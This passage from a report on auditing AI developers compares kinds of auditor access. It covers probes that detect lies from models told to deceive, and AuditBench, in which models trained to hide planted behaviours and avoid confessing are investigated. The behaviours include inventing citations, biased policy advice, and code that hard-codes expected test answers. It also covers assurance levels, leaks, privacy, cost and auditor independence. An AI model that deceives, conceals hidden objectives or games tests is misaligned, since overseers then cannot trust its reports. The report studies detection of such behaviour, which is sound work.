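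The third task was to detect lies by four open-weight language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The models had instructions either to answer truthfully or to deceive, and the probe had to recognise the lies without seeing those instructions. With 3,000 example conversations but no access to the model's internal layers, the average AUC was 90%. With 100 conversations and one layer, it was 92%, and with 3,000 conversations and one layer, it was 98%. Each further layer added a point or less.

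This suggests that a developer could sometimes give an auditor most of what the task requires without opening the whole model. But the amount varied between models. Using only the text of the replies, the probe had an AUC of 78% for Mistral's model and 91% for Google's Gemma, and its results for Mistral's model kept improving with deeper layers.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lies they had not been trained on. With full access and the most data, their average AUC fell from 99% to 67%. On one kind, where a model under pressure chose a different answer from the one it normally gave, the probes for two of the models performed close to chance. More conversations often made this problem worse, and more access sometimes did too, probably because the probes had learned the peculiarities of one kind of lie. Auditors won't usually have a labelled collection of the lies a commercial model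 tells, so the 98% figure is a poor guide to what an audit would achieve.

### Fifty-six models with planted behaviours

In *AuditBench*, by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), the auditor isn't told what to look for, unlike in the lie detection task. The researchers trained versions of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or subtly favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, through example conversations or through documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models.

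The investigator was an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5. It examined each model 16 times with each set of tools, and at the end of each run it could make ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

| Tools available to the investigator, in addition to ordinary chat | Share of successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text without the chat format, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
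| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same kind of help | 53.2% |
| Choosing the first words of the model's answer, with the same kind of help | 51.6% |
| Any one of these three without the helper | 34.5–35.0% |
| Adjusting the model's internal activity towards honesty (white-box) | 22.3% |

White-box tools did worse than the best black-box ones. On the easiest group of models, they raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models whose training had explicitly penalised confessions, the investigator did slightly worse with them than with chat alone. In the hardest group, which had this training and had also learned from example conversations, no tool of any kind improved on chat by more than 2.1 points.

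This result may not contradict Casper and colleagues' argument for white-box access, because the study measured how well one investigator, Haiku 4.5, used the tools, and it often used them badly. In one case, a white-box tool pointed to the input formats of programming contests. This was a strong clue, because the audited model's hidden behaviour was to write code that gave the expected answers to specific tests without solving the problem. But the investigator then asked general questions about puzzles. Haiku 4.5 is a small model from 2025, and a stronger model or a skilled person might make better use of such clues. Sheshadri and colleagues concluded that the support built around a tool, such as a helper model that writes prompts, matters as much as the tool itself, though they think this may change as investigators improve.

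"Black-box" access here also includes more than a public chatbot offers. The best tools required permission to remove the chat format or write part of the model's answer, neither of which ordinary chat products allow. An auditor who can only chat should expect a result closer to the 35.5%. Even that may be optimistic, because researchers trained in each behaviour deliberately and narrowly, which may make it easier to find than one that arose by accident.

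Neither study gave the auditor a full pretraining corpus, provenance records or a developer's internal test results, so they provide little evidence about outside-the-box access. Neither tested what an auditor can discover by retraining the model, which is a large part of the case for white-box access.

An earlier experiment by Marks and colleagues is closer to the question. Four teams looked for an objective that researchers had trained a model to conceal, and three found it. Goyal and colleagues report that the teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the team limited to an API failed. That is encouraging, but one failed team is very little evidence that access made the difference. Because the successful teams had both the weights and the data, we also can't tell from the comparison how much the data contributed. The experiment didn't test how well auditors could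 find a relevant document among the billions in a commercial corpus.

### Four levels of assurance

Because audits differ so much in depth, readers need to know how much confidence a particular one deserves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

| Level | Typical length | Main access | Feasible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | API access to several versions, with filters on or off; some internal documents; written statements about training | Yes, as of January 2026 |
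| AAL-2, moderate | Months at least | Some internal information about key systems; samples of training logs; parts of the training data; records of computing use and past incidents; interviews across the company | Expected in early to mid-2026, with investment |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; extensive continuous monitoring; authority to examine any area of concern | Not yet |
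| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | A full understanding of the company's systems, computing hardware and decision-making, with checks designed to detect active deception | Not yet |

They recommend AAL-1 for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Audits at these levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate fraud. AAL-4 should let an auditor rule out any deception serious enough to affect the audit's conclusions.

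METR's six days at OpenAI don't fit neatly into one level. The team had interviews and detailed records of an incident, which are typical of AAL-2, but six days is much shorter than even AAL-1 normally takes.

Brundage and colleagues describe the top two levels as not yet technically or organisationally feasible, and call for research and pilots to change this. The levels are technically difficult because an auditor who can't assume that the company is honest needs records the company can't forge, and cryptographic proofs don't yet cover the full training of a leading model. The auditor would also have to account for the company's computing hardware, because the company could train or run an undeclared model on unchecked chips. They are organisationally difficult because AAL-3 calls for many specialist subcontractors and a lead auditor who stays for years, and there are still few qualified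 auditors.

At AAL-1, an auditor can judge little more than the system being examined. At higher levels, auditors can increasingly judge the company as a whole. That wider scope matters in cases like the Hugging Face attack, where most of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. An auditor who had tested only ChatGPT would never have encountered that model.

AAL-2 has an important gap for auditing claims about data. Parts of a corpus may be enough to check how a developer cleans its text or roughly what the text contains. But to show that a certain book is absent, or that nobody planted 250 documents among billions, an auditor needs to be able to search the whole corpus, even if the rest of the audit is fairly modest.

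### Which claims need which access?

It therefore makes more sense to start from the claim being audited than to assume that a higher assurance level is always better. Each row below assumes that the auditor also has evidence that the records and the model are genuine.

| The developer's claim | Access the auditor needs | What less access could miss |
|---|---|---|
| A text was, or was not, in the training data | A searchable copy of the whole corpus from every stage of training; freedom to choose the searches; permission to read a sample of the matches | Near-copies, other languages and anything outside a sample |
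| The data came from lawful sources, and the developer removed personal information | Provenance records, licences and download logs; the filtering code; a sample of what it kept and rejected | A pirated file identical to a purchased one; personal details in an unusual format |
| The product behaves acceptably now | The exact version in use, with its instructions, filters and tools; enough queries; a representative sample of real conversations | Failures that appear only in real use or in certain combinations of settings |
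| The model has no hidden dangerous ability or behaviour | Versions without safeguards; raw text input and token probabilities; internal activity; the ability to retrain the model; post-training data | Knowledge that the model refuses to share; behaviour that ordinary chat doesn't bring out |
| The product will remain reliable | Change logs, incident data and samples of later use; notice of updates; the right to repeat the tests | An update, a new group of users or a trigger that appears only after the audit |

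Auditors cannot fully prove the last two claims with any amount of access, but the access listed gives them a much better chance of finding out if either is false.

A hospital buying a chatbot mostly needs someone to check how the chatbot behaves now and whether it stays reliable. An auditor could do much of that without seeing the weights or the pretraining corpus, if the seller shares its change logs and lets the auditor return. A newspaper that wants to know whether a developer trained on its archive needs someone to search the corpus, and being able to retrain the model would hardly help.

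Auditors' freedom to choose the questions matters in every row. A developer that picks the search terms can avoid terms likely to turn up embarrassing results without falsifying anything. METR could request more data, which led to the set of 1,196 transcripts, but it had already agreed not to ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern.

### Leaks and trade secrets

Companies have reason to worry about leaks, because a copy of the weights would be very valuable to a competitor and some internal calculations can reveal weights indirectly. Casper and colleagues warn that a developer could reveal too much by sharing the results of multiplying the weights by the model's internal activity. They suggest letting developers object to particular requests and having a process to settle any disputes. Who settles them would matter, since a developer who made the final decision could refuse the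 most revealing requests.

Casper and colleagues propose technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. With de facto white-box access, the weights stay on the developer's servers. For freer access, the auditor can work in a secure room on site, much as inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency visit nuclear facilities. Contracts can forbid disclosure and specify who may see what, as they do for financial auditors. The researchers also point out that AI companies constantly recruit one another's staff, who may bring a competitor more useful knowledge than an auditor would.

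The measures that Reuters describes have drawbacks. An employee who watches the auditors can see what they suspect, and other staff may speak less freely in front of that employee. A ban on working at two companies at once is a more ordinary precaution against conflicts of interest, but it would further limit how many companies the small number of experts could audit at a time.

An auditor may want to keep test questions from the developer, while the developer wants to keep the model from the auditor. Secure hardware could protect both, but MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) summarises a report on why this is difficult. Secure hardware normally protects one user from the machine's owner, but here it has to protect two users from each other. They could agree in advance on a public program for the machine to run, but that stops working when each has to add private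 code, such as the developer's software for running the model and the auditor's software for marking the answers.

### Privacy

The corpus and the usage logs contain other people's personal information as well as the company's trade secrets. Auditors would rarely need to read much of this material. A program can search the whole corpus and return only counts and a few matches, with names removed where possible. Brundage and colleagues also suggest using AI to summarise or analyse material that is too sensitive to share directly.

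But someone has to check the program's results, as Elazar and colleagues did with their search for phone numbers. That means reading some of the documents the program flagged and some it didn't. A reasonable compromise is to let a few named people read small random samples of both, in a secure room and under a duty of confidentiality. AI summaries are a weaker substitute, as METR's experience with GPT-5.6 Sol shows.

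### Cost

METR estimates that its team used about $400,000 worth of computing in six days. The team's rate limit on the model also mattered, and OpenAI eventually raised it from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. An auditor with a legal right to the same transcripts but no budget could not have analysed them in six days.

Laws and contracts should therefore specify how many queries and how much computing power auditors get, as well as what they can access. Goyal and colleagues make this their main recommendation. In their fairness task, an auditor with too few queries gained little from seeing inside the model. For claims about data, the developer could reduce the cost by building one search index for all approved auditors to use. The Apertus index showed that a developer can build one cheaply.

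The price of an audit is still likely to rule out many people and groups with good reasons to ask for one, such as individual authors and patients' groups. Shared audits could help, with one team checking a developer's corpus for many claimants at once, but somebody would have to pay that team.

### Independence

AI companies often pay the auditors who examine them. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, the AI arm of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, according to Stan. The Next Web reported that Anthropic was paying the firm and had said in the announcement that this was not how it should work. Financial auditors also take fees from the companies they audit, but they work under common standards and a regulator that can punish them.

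Brundage and colleagues want similar protections for AI. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships and wait before moving between jobs at an auditor and an AI company. Standard terms would make it harder for a company to shop around for a lenient auditor. The company could correct factual errors in a draft but not influence its conclusions. Its board, and in some cases a regulator, would receive the full report even if the public saw a shorter one. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees auditors of American public companies, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

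These rules would help with money and publication, but an auditor also depends on the company for future access. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation, though it accepted the computing credits. It still acknowledged that its work relies on good relationships with AI companies, and that it had worried about discouraging them from inviting outside investigators in future. This affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions, although METR stands by its conclusions. An auditor with a legal right to return would have less reason to worry about being invited back.
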